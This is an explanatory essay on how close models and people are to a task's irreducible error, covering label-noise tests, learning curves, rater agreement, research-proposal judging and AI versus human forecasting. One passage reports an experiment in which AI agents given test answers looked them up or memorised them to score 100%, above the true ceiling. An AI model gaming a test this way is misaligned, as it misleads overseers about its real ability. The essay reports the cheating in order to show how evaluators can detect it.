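At the clinic described earlier, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk. Predicting each patient's outcome by copying that of a perfectly matched patient is wrong for 18% of the first group and 48% of the second, or 33% overall. From this error rate, the formula puts the irreducible error between 21% and 33%, and the true value is 25%. Taking a majority vote among more matched patients narrows the range. With nine, the irreducible error must be at least three quarters of the observed error.

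Perfect matches require unlimited data. With too few cases, the nearest neighbor is a different sort of patient, so the copying rule makes extra mistakes and both limits rise. In the clinic example, the blood test lowers the true floor to 15%, and 25% of patients return overall. If the records were so sparse that the "nearest" patient was effectively random, the copying rule would err 37.5% of the time, and the supposed lower limit would be 25%, 10 points above the true floor.

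Estimators of irreducible error are hard to check on real data because the true value is unknown. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) tested them by adding a known amount of noise to the labels. Suppose the best known model for a yes/no task has a 4% error rate, so the irreducible error is between 0% and 4%. If a researcher replaces half of the labels with coin flips, the new irreducible error must be between 25% and 27%. An estimator that gives 35% is therefore wrong, even though the original irreducible error is still unknown.

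The researchers tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets, at many levels of noise. Nearest-neighbor methods gave the best lower limits on the irreducible error, but no estimator was best for both the lower and upper limits. Results also depended heavily on how the data was represented, because two images with similar raw pixels may show quite different things. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as random guessing, the best lower limit scored 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.29 for a set of short movie reviews. A score of 0.00 on Yelp reviews meant little, because the best model's error rate there was 28%, so the test couldn't rule out a wide range of estimates.

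*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using written tasks whose irreducible error is known exactly. The tasks are set in three small invented worlds with complete rules. In one, eight qualities of a paper and a hidden random adjustment determine whether a conference accepts it. A model reads a memo that describes some or all of these qualities. To calculate the true probability of acceptance, the researchers take every hidden situation that would produce the same memo, weight each by its probability, and find the share that ends in acceptance. The irreducible error is 3.4% when the memo covers all eight qualities, 9.1% when it omits novelty, and 10.9% when it also omits technical validity.

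Nearest-neighbor estimates did poorly in the two worlds where the researchers tried them, peer review and credit risk. The estimated range often lay entirely above the true floor, even with 4,000 cases, and the problem was worst when the floor was low. Removing irrelevant details from the data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An analyst who trusted these estimates would conclude that models had less room to improve than they did.

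Asking a language model for the probabilities and averaging those would take fewer resources, but the same experiments give a reason for caution. In the peer-review world, GPT-5.6 Luna gave worse probabilities on average after seeing 50 past decisions than after seeing none. Ishida and colleagues had earlier found that averaging a neural network's own uncertainty estimates tended to underestimate the irreducible error, because such networks are often overconfident.

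### Extending a learning curve

A model's error usually falls as it gets larger or trains on more data, but each further gain costs more than the last. Researchers often describe this with a curve of the form

loss = E + a part that shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

The constant E is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that this loss splits into two parts, much as the Brier score does. One part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The other is the conditional entropy of the task, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows every true probability. Under the paper's assumptions, a model's loss approaches this entropy as its size and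 data grow without limit, so E estimates the floor on the loss. This floor doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

Nobody can train an unlimited model, so E comes from extending a fitted curve, and the answer depends on which type of curve the researcher chooses. Suppose a model errs on 40% of cases after 1,000 training examples, 30% after 10,000 and 25% after 100,000. Three quite ordinary curves pass through all three points:

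| Type of curve | Error after 1,000,000 examples | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay toward a constant | 25% | 25% |
| Power law plus a constant | 22.5% | 20% |
| Constant plus a term that shrinks with the logarithm of the data | 22% | 10% |

Ten times more data would rule out the first curve. It would hardly distinguish the other two, because their predictions would differ by only half a percentage point, even though their error floors differ by ten points.

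*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of extrapolation by fitting curves to the early part of a series of results and comparing them with the later results. The typical error was about 0.02 over short ranges. Over long ranges, the power law's error grew more slowly than the exponential's and stayed below 0.03. However, predicting the next few points is easier than finding the limit. Even with extra constraints on the fit, later results exceeded the fitted ceiling 2.4% of the time over short ranges, and 8.9% of the time on the IFBench benchmark. These rates come from only six series. The paper also treats each ceiling as relative to the language models sampled, so a different model could have a different ceiling on the same benchmark.

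A learning curve can also level off because one method or source of data is exhausted, as with protein shapes before AlphaFold.

### When a model scores below the floor

An error rate below the estimated floor may only be luck. At the clinic, the best possible predictor errs on 25% of patients on average, but its observed error over 100 patients would typically vary by about 4 points above or below that. Over 10,000 patients the variation shrinks to 0.4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a large gap.

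If a model's error is below the estimated floor by more than luck would explain, Inoshita always treats the gap as a warning, never as evidence of superhuman performance. The estimated floor may be wrong, the model may have seen the test labels, or the scoring may use a different kind of label from the one used to estimate the floor. To avoid creating such gaps, the method splits the raters of each text into two groups, using one to estimate the floor and the other to score the model, so that the same accidental choices by a few raters don't affect both numbers.

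To produce the cheating case deliberately, Dai and colleagues asked an AI agent to write a program to predict outcomes in their invented worlds, and in some trials they also gave it the test answers. Many of the programs looked up or memorized the answers and scored 100%, well above the ceiling. When the researchers graded the same predictions against the true probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes, the agents' average accuracy fell below the ceiling. The true probabilities aren't available in real cases, so an overseer who suspects this kind of cheating has to test the system on outcomes that hadn't yet occurred when it made its predictions.

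## What does disagreement among raters say about the ceiling?

The easiest way to look for a task's ceiling is to have two people do the same work separately and count how often they give the same answer. If two radiologists read the same hundred scans, for example, the share on which they agree is their inter-annotator agreement. Agreement sets only loose limits on how well a model can predict what raters will say, and it may have nothing to do with how well a model can predict the truth. Many researchers have treated it as the ceiling, but an overseer cannot rely on counting disagreements to find tasks where a model has little room to outperform people.

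### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is high whenever one answer is common. Two radiologists who each call 90% of scans normal, but pick the scans at random, still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If the radiologists actually agree on 91% of scans, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

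Raw agreement and kappa can give opposite impressions of the same labels. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated AI benchmarks, three people sorted Danish test questions into two categories. Pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time on average, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.25, and its margin of error included zero. These figures imply that about 92% of the labels fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced 85% agreement. Another statistic that is less affected by lopsided labels was 0.88.

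The result also depends on what counts as agreeing. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), practitioners scored how much engineering practices improve a system's quality. Pairs of practitioners gave identical scores 74% of the time, for a kappa of 0.4. Counting scores one level apart as a match raised agreement to 86% and kappa to 0.69. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, advises researchers to choose a measure that suits the task and to report its margin of error and the pattern of disagreements.

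### The old rule

The idea that human agreement sets a ceiling for machines goes back at least to 1992, when William Gale, Kenneth Church and David Yarowsky published *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. Such programs decide, for example, whether "bank" in a sentence means a business or the side of a river. Always choosing a word's most common sense was right about 75% of the time, which they took as the lower bound. For the upper bound they used agreement among human judges, because nobody can measure a program's accuracy more reliably than people can supply the right answers. Estimates of that agreement varied widely, from 68% in an earlier study to 96.8% in theirs, which used quite different conditions.

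Later researchers often treated this point about measurement as a limit on what machines could do. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement among raters approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. On Albanian and Spanish tweets, the classifier barely beat random guessing but nearly matched the raters' level of agreement, so by this rule it had almost no room to improve. But many of the Spanish labels were low quality, and more careful raters might have raised the supposed limit.

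*Rule Writing or Annotation* applies a related rule to people marking noun phrases in sentences. It treats each person's score against an expert answer key as an effective upper bound for any system trained on that person's labels. The seven people scored between 84 and 93 out of 100, and the systems came close to their trainers' scores. This fits the rule, but a system can average out random mistakes in its trainer's labels, so it could still score higher than its trainer.

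### What a disagreement rate implies

Suppose two raters answer a yes/no question independently, and each says "yes" with the same probability p. The lowest possible error in predicting either rater is then e, the smaller of p and 1 − p. Like two perfectly matched cases, the raters differ with probability

d = 2e(1 − e).

As before, e can't exceed d. Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

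A whole task contains items with different values of d, and D is their average. The Bayes error is the average of e, which can't exceed D because no single e exceeds its d. It is lowest when every item is equally contentious. The curve for e gets steeper as d grows, so concentrating the same amount of disagreement in fewer items raises the average. Therefore

(1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ D.

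These are Cover and Hart's limits, written differently.

The early preference data behind chatbots gives a realistic value for D. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the people OpenAI hired to compare pairs of answers from its model InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. With D = 0.27, the lowest possible error in predicting one rater's choice is between 16% and 27%, so the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It would be 84% if every comparison split people 84 to 16, because a model could always choose the popular answer. It would be 73% if people were unanimous on 46% of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

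OpenAI's model of these preferences predicted its own raters' choices 72.4% of the time. It could have been more than 11 points below the ceiling, although by the old rule it had reached it.

| Agreement between two raters | Best possible accuracy at predicting one of them |
|---|---|
| 53% | 53% to 62% |
| 68% | 68% to 80% |
| 73% | 73% to 84% |
| 81% | 81% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

The 81% row matches later preference data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that, excluding ties, two people comparing chatbot answers agreed 81% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. Collecting more labels per item narrows the range because it shows whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few items. With enough labels, the soft-label method described earlier can replace these limits.

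### Models that beat agreement

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the old rule with simulated raters. Each item had a single measurement, and the higher it was, the more likely each of two raters was to say "yes". A simple model learned from 1,000 labels, half from each rater, and then the model and both raters labeled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35. Without kappa's correction for chance, raters like these agree on about 59% of items, and the best possible predictor matches either of them on about 67%.

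The model agrees with a rater more often than another rater does because the model is consistent. A rater who leans 60% toward "yes" on an item still answers "no" 40% of the time, but the model outputs "yes" every time. Both answers are therefore partly random when two raters are compared, but only one is when a rater is compared with the model.

The researchers then made the simulation harder. They gave the raters different thresholds for saying "yes", hid a variable from the model that the raters could see, or made the model's answers partly random. The model still beat the agreement between raters in 46 of 54 combinations. Differences between the raters increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than they were to each other. In seven of the eight combinations where it lost, its answers were partly random. In the eighth, the raters were highly consistent,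 shared the same threshold and relied heavily on the hidden variable. Real raters often have information the model lacks, for instance when radiologists know a patient's history and the model has only the scan.

Real systems had already scored higher than the agreement among raters. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen that found 20 such systems across six papers, on tasks ranging from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies. Low agreement still suggests that a model will probably do poorly, since agreement and model performance were moderately correlated (0.48) in the first simulation.

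A model that exceeds the usual rate of agreement among raters isn't necessarily better than they are at the task. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) trained models to tell normal from abnormal recordings of brain activity, a task on which specialists usually agree 82% to 88% of the time. The models exceeded that range on a collection labeled by one team, because a model can learn that team's habits, possibly including its mistakes. On another collection, where the researchers expected the usual limit to roughly apply, the models only approached the top of the range.

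### Slips and settled opinions

Two people can disagree because one of them clicked the wrong button or because they hold different views. Asking each person the same question twice helps separate these causes. Suppose people repeat their own answer 90% of the time but agree with someone else only 75% of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, these two rates would be equal, so slips can't explain all of it. At these rates, two people hold different settled opinions on about 19% of the items.

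For this reason, *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring how often raters agree with themselves as well as with each other. It finds that language researchers hardly ever report self-agreement, although the measure is common in some areas of medicine. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, raters agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset but one, so part of their disagreement was stable.

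Larger panels lead to the same conclusion. Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal (2020) built the dataset ChaosNLI by asking 100 people about each of several thousand short texts, usually whether one sentence follows from another. On a noticeable share of the texts, people were too divided for a few careless raters to be the explanation. The best models' accuracy fell from almost perfect on texts where people agreed to barely above chance on texts where they didn't.

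*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often people contradict themselves, removes that noise, and compares a classifier with each person's remaining opinion instead of with the majority vote. When the task was spotting toxic comments, this lowered a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier can match the majority vote almost perfectly and still give answers that many users think are wrong, because the vote leaves out the minority's opinions. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticizes the usual practice of treating such variation as noise to minimize, because that practice assumes every item has one true label.

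### When raters agree on a mistake, or see nothing

For much of the twentieth century, most doctors agreed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most of them. A model trained before then to match doctors' explanations could have scored close to 100% while being wrong about most patients. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* describes two common shortcuts when nobody knows the true answers: treating people's pooled labels as the truth, and treating their agreement as the best possible performance. Both would have hidden how much a model could improve on doctors' explanations of ulcers.

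Low agreement can be just as misleading. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors hadn't known that the photographs showed a person's sex. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance at telling sex from such photographs.

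Two people guessing at random agree half the time, so D is 0.5 and both limits on the Bayes error equal 50%. That is correct for predicting their guesses, but the Bayes error for predicting sex from the same photographs is close to zero. The disagreement formula limits how well anyone can predict the raters' answers, and it limits performance on the real task only if those answers define what is correct.

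Some of this headroom was teachable. Delavari and colleagues studied what a similar network relied on and confirmed five differences between men's and women's eyes, including more branches in the blood vessels of men's eyes. They taught these differences to the ophthalmologists, whose accuracy then rose well above chance.

### Chance, slips and values

Disagreement among raters doesn't measure noise in the world. At the clinic described earlier, two doctors who both follow the best rule agree on every patient, and both are wrong on 25% of them. An overseer can measure this kind of error only by comparing predictions with many patients' later outcomes.

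Noise in the labels is easier to deal with, because an overseer can ask more people. When every comparison splits people 84 to 16, one rater matches another 73% of the time. The majority vote of three raters matches a fourth 79% of the time, which removes more than half of the best model's lead over a single rater. An AI that beats a single reviewer may therefore have little advantage over a small panel.

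Adding raters doesn't settle a dispute about values. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, asking another thousand people measures the split more precisely but doesn't determine whether a website should remove the joke. A more capable AI has no hidden right answer to find either, unless some people's views rest on a mistake it could correct. The overseer then has to decide whose views count and check that the AI follows that decision.

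Contested items also make poor tests of skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that if the correct label for each item is about 60% certain, anyone's expected accuracy is about 60%, and a score above 80% on 100 items is almost impossible. In its experiments, models that did much worse than people on clear items scored higher than people on uncertain ones. An overseer who tested an AI only on contested items could easily mistake a bad system for an expert one.

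### Reviewing the same papers twice

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014 the organizers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Both committees accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101, but they split on the other 43. They agreed on 74% of papers, with a kappa of 0.33. A machine that rejected every paper would also have agreed with either committee about 74% of the time. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

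A larger experiment in 2021 produced similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. With D = 0.23, the best possible accuracy at predicting one committee's decisions from the paper alone is between 77% and 87%. The error of at least 13% is higher than the earlier ICLR estimates, which left out this kind of variation between reviewers.

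The experiments don't show how well anyone could identify good research. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference's program, followed up on its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if Cortes and Lawrence are right, human reviewers could screen out an AI's weak research much more reliably than they could pick its best.

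### Choosing between safety proposals

If AI systems come to do much of the research on AI safety, someone will have to judge which of their ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models do this. An AI system wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

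Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If that figure is exact, no model could have predicted one researcher's choice more than 62% of the time from the proposals alone. Overall agreement was 49% after discussion. Agreement rose only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these were less than a fifth of the comparisons.

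The benchmark keeps only pairs that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs is 77%. That estimate combines scores from different people. A more usual calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Both figures describe unusually clear cases, so they don't show that researchers can reliably judge a typical proposal. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers.

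Recordings of the discussions show why raters had disagreed. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one rater misreading the proposal and 9% to one rater not knowing about earlier work, which more time or better preparation could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could settle some of those. In 21% of cases, raters differed over how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement estimated that raters had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

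The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On same-question pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question most directly, although they were instructed not to. At a low reasoning setting, Fable 5 scored only 48% overall. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

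These results measure agreement with people, so people's higher scores are less reassuring for human oversight than they look. A model that recognized good research better than the ten researchers would lose points on every pair where it was right and they were wrong.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead scored research by its results. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or person chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempt with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments for a fixed problem is a narrower skill than choosing which problem to study, and *TASTE* didn't test Opus 5.5. Still, the comparison with experts was possible only because the experiments produced scores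 that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

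## How close are the best human forecasters to the limit?

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems forecast short-range world events about as well as the best human forecasters. Several results suggest that both can still improve, and their similar performance doesn't show that either is near the ceiling. Forecasting is the main test of the low-ceiling argument because Narayanan and Kapoor named it as a task where AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. It is also a fairly objective test, since forecasts are scored against what happens rather than by a judge's opinion.

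### Bots against professionals on FutureEval

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs a tournament series called FutureEval. It compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professional forecasters whom Metaculus calls Pros. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the procedure for early 2026:

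1. Metaculus opened a question every two hours, and the bots had an hour and a half to submit their probabilities.
2. Ten Pros, whom Metaculus had picked for their records on the site, had three days to answer each of a random third of the questions. They could read each other's forecasts, but the bots could not.
3. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros didn't get, and the top ten became the bot team. A bot therefore couldn't join the team by getting lucky on the questions that decided the match.
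4. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The bot team's score on a yes/no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero is a tie. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score −20. If the bots gave it 49.4%, they score −1.2.

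| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no steady improvement. The gap then almost vanished within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season, meaning that two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than these did.

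That isn't proof that the teams are equal. The p-value implies the wide interval in the last row of the table. Where the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, it would allow a typical bot forecast of anything from 47% to 53%. Scott Alexander's most cautious guess about the best possible AI, 54% where the market gives 50%, would be worth about 8 points on an evenly balanced question. It would be worth less on the many questions whose answers are nearly settled, so one season could easily miss it. (How many questions it takes to separate two good forecasters is the subject of a later section.)

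The Pros still lead as individuals. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring, and in the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots matched the Pros as a team because combining forecasts improved their scores. Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in the spring, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better. The Pros had already seen each other's forecasts, so they probably had fewer independent mistakes left to cancel out. But adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

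In the spring, the bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number (3.47) and behind on yes/no questions (−2.51). The Pros did better on 64% of all questions, but their losses were by larger margins than their wins. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few questions can determine the result for a whole season.

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots answer the same fifty or so questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the summer standings on 20 August, when a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. Luck plays a large part in them. Only two of the people in the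 spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### ForecastBench and its two-year-old human scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has 500 questions in each round. Software generates half of them from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The rest come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. Forecasters see the price from ten days before their answers are due.

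*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for the strongest system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events that nobody can look up in a table. The institute warned that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead.

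This comparison rests on little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled. AI systems have since answered as many as 3,000 different ones. To compare the two groups, the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, also objects that superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and keep updating. It also thinks the questions are a poor sample of what clients ask. It points out that "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question even though the answer comes from climate records.

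Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, but these objections to ForecastBench are reasonable. They apply less to FutureEval, where the Pros made their forecasts in 2026, answered the same questions as the bots, and could discuss them. The complaint about question selection still partly applies, because FutureEval's questions are also short-range and must have clear answers.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In mid-November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still based its conclusion that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions on the July comparison and the Metaculus Cup.

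### How much of the skill is in the price?

A forecaster who sees a market price can do well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, which is close to copying.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares how the institute's own baseline models did on the same questions with and without the price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the models typically scored only 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, more than the models typically scored even when they had it.

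Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market price, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate look because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Judged on their own, both beat the market on the Brier score, Cassi by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017 (0.083 against 0.100 on their 57 questions).

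ForecastBench compares each entry with the market price on the day the forecast was due, ten days after the price shown in the prompt. The newer price is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so a forecaster could improve on the price in the prompt and still lose. Dominus therefore understates the difficulty of the test by describing the result as a failure to beat the price that forecasters were shown. The result is good evidence that most systems add little to the market, but weak evidence that forecasts can't be more accurate than the market price.

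### Why a tie doesn't reveal the ceiling

Suppose AI and the best human forecasters both average 0.10 on the Brier score. The lowest achievable average could be 0.095, which would leave almost no room to improve, or 0.04, which would leave much more. We couldn't tell which from their scores, because we can't observe the true probabilities.

Good calibration doesn't show how close forecasters are to the limit either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of the individual cases, as the earlier example of 50% labels showed.

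The other problem is timing, since any AI that overtakes people must first match them. Alexander's test is therefore whether AI keeps improving after that. If it doesn't, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion too.

He based his timetable on the trend in July 2026, when he put the Pros at 36 on Metaculus's scale and the best bots at about 31, with bots gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots would catch up in about six months and lead by about 6 points by July 2027. He expected to have a good idea of the answer by then and a decisive one by July 2028. The near-tie in the summer FutureEval season suggests that parity arrived ahead of this schedule. It doesn't yet show how fast the bots will improve after parity, since their gain between spring and summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

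A plateau would support the low-ceiling argument, but it could have other causes:

- **Copying.** A system that leans on market prices will level off near the market's accuracy, wherever the true ceiling is. The Financial Times tested one AI system on US interest rate decisions and found it level with the market, according to Good Judgment's summary. The system's own explanations cited market trackers as a main source.
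- **Shared models.** All ten of the best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. If one family of models stalls, most of the leading bots could stall with it.
- **Better-equipped people.** De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. FutureEval only measures the difference between the teams, so if AI improves both equally, the score stays at zero while both get closer to the ceiling.

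The last of these seems the most serious for Alexander's test. A fairer version would also compare both teams over time with a baseline that AI doesn't improve, such as a simple rule based on past frequencies.

To avoid waiting for events to resolve, researchers usually run a backtest, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims of parity rested on backtests whose results nobody had reliably reproduced on large samples of live questions. Backtests can mislead because the model may have learned the answer in training, or a web search may return an article written after the event.

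Computer games offer a more promising way around the problem. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game and play it out many times to see how often each outcome follows from the same position. With 400 replays, they could estimate a probability near 50% to within about 5 percentage points, and then compute the floor directly. The result would apply only to Freeciv, because real-world events can't be replayed.

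### Signs of room above people and markets

Superforecasters working from public information may be able to improve consistently on market prices, which would mean that those prices don't already reflect everything that can be learned from public information. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races as of the day before the election. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

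This is weaker evidence than it looks. In Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%, and the Democrat won. That race accounts for about two fifths of the gap. Superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. A single correct hunch that Democrats would do well could explain most of the result, so it is closer to one success than to 16 independent ones.

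Combining forecasts gives better evidence of how close the best human forecasters are to the limit. The investment firm Bridgewater described its AI system, AIA Forecaster, in a 2025 technical report. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system did worse than the market price, but a blend of the two did better than the price alone.

Averaging a good forecast with a worse one can improve it. Suppose an event's true probability is 60%, the market price is 70% and the AI's forecast is 46%. The forecaster's own error, the first term of the Brier formula, is 0.10² = 0.010 for the market and 0.14² = 0.020 for the AI. The average of the two forecasts is 58%, with an error of 0.0004, because one was too high and the other too low. For averaging to improve on the price across many questions, the AI must add information missing from the price or cancel some of the traders' mistakes,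 and in either case the price's Brier score was above the floor.

Some of the remaining errors are also systematic, so forecasters can correct them without exceptional foresight. The study of a million questions found a tendency to overestimate or underestimate outcomes in some highly consequential areas. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, but repeated misses in the same direction are hard to explain by chance.

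### Bias, information and noise

The BIN model, which Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers published in 2021, sorts forecasters' errors into three kinds. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as giving every war too high a probability. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster gives different answers to equivalent questions on different days. The third is lack of information, meaning that the forecasts don't vary enough with what is going to happen.

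Satopää and colleagues used a model in which an event happens if a hidden quantity ends up above a threshold. Each forecaster receives a distorted signal of that quantity. The part of the signal that moves with the quantity is information, the part that moves independently of it is noise, and a constant shift is bias. They fitted the model to forecasts from a four-year tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. Training people in probability, putting them in teams and selecting the best performers each raised accuracy, partly by reducing noise.

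A simpler calculation shows how much teams can gain this way. If a forecaster's probabilities are all 5 points too high and also scatter by 10 points around that level, the expected penalty above the Brier floor is

0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0125.

Averaging the forecasts of ten such people with independent scatter divides the second part by ten, so the penalty falls to 0.0035. Most of that comes from the bias they share, which averaging can't reduce.

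Bias and noise don't come from chance in the world, so any that remain in a person's forecasts are room for improvement. Missing information is harder to classify, because some of it can be found with enough effort and some doesn't exist until the event happens. The BIN model can't separate these two kinds, so it can show that forecasters are below the limit but not that they have reached it.

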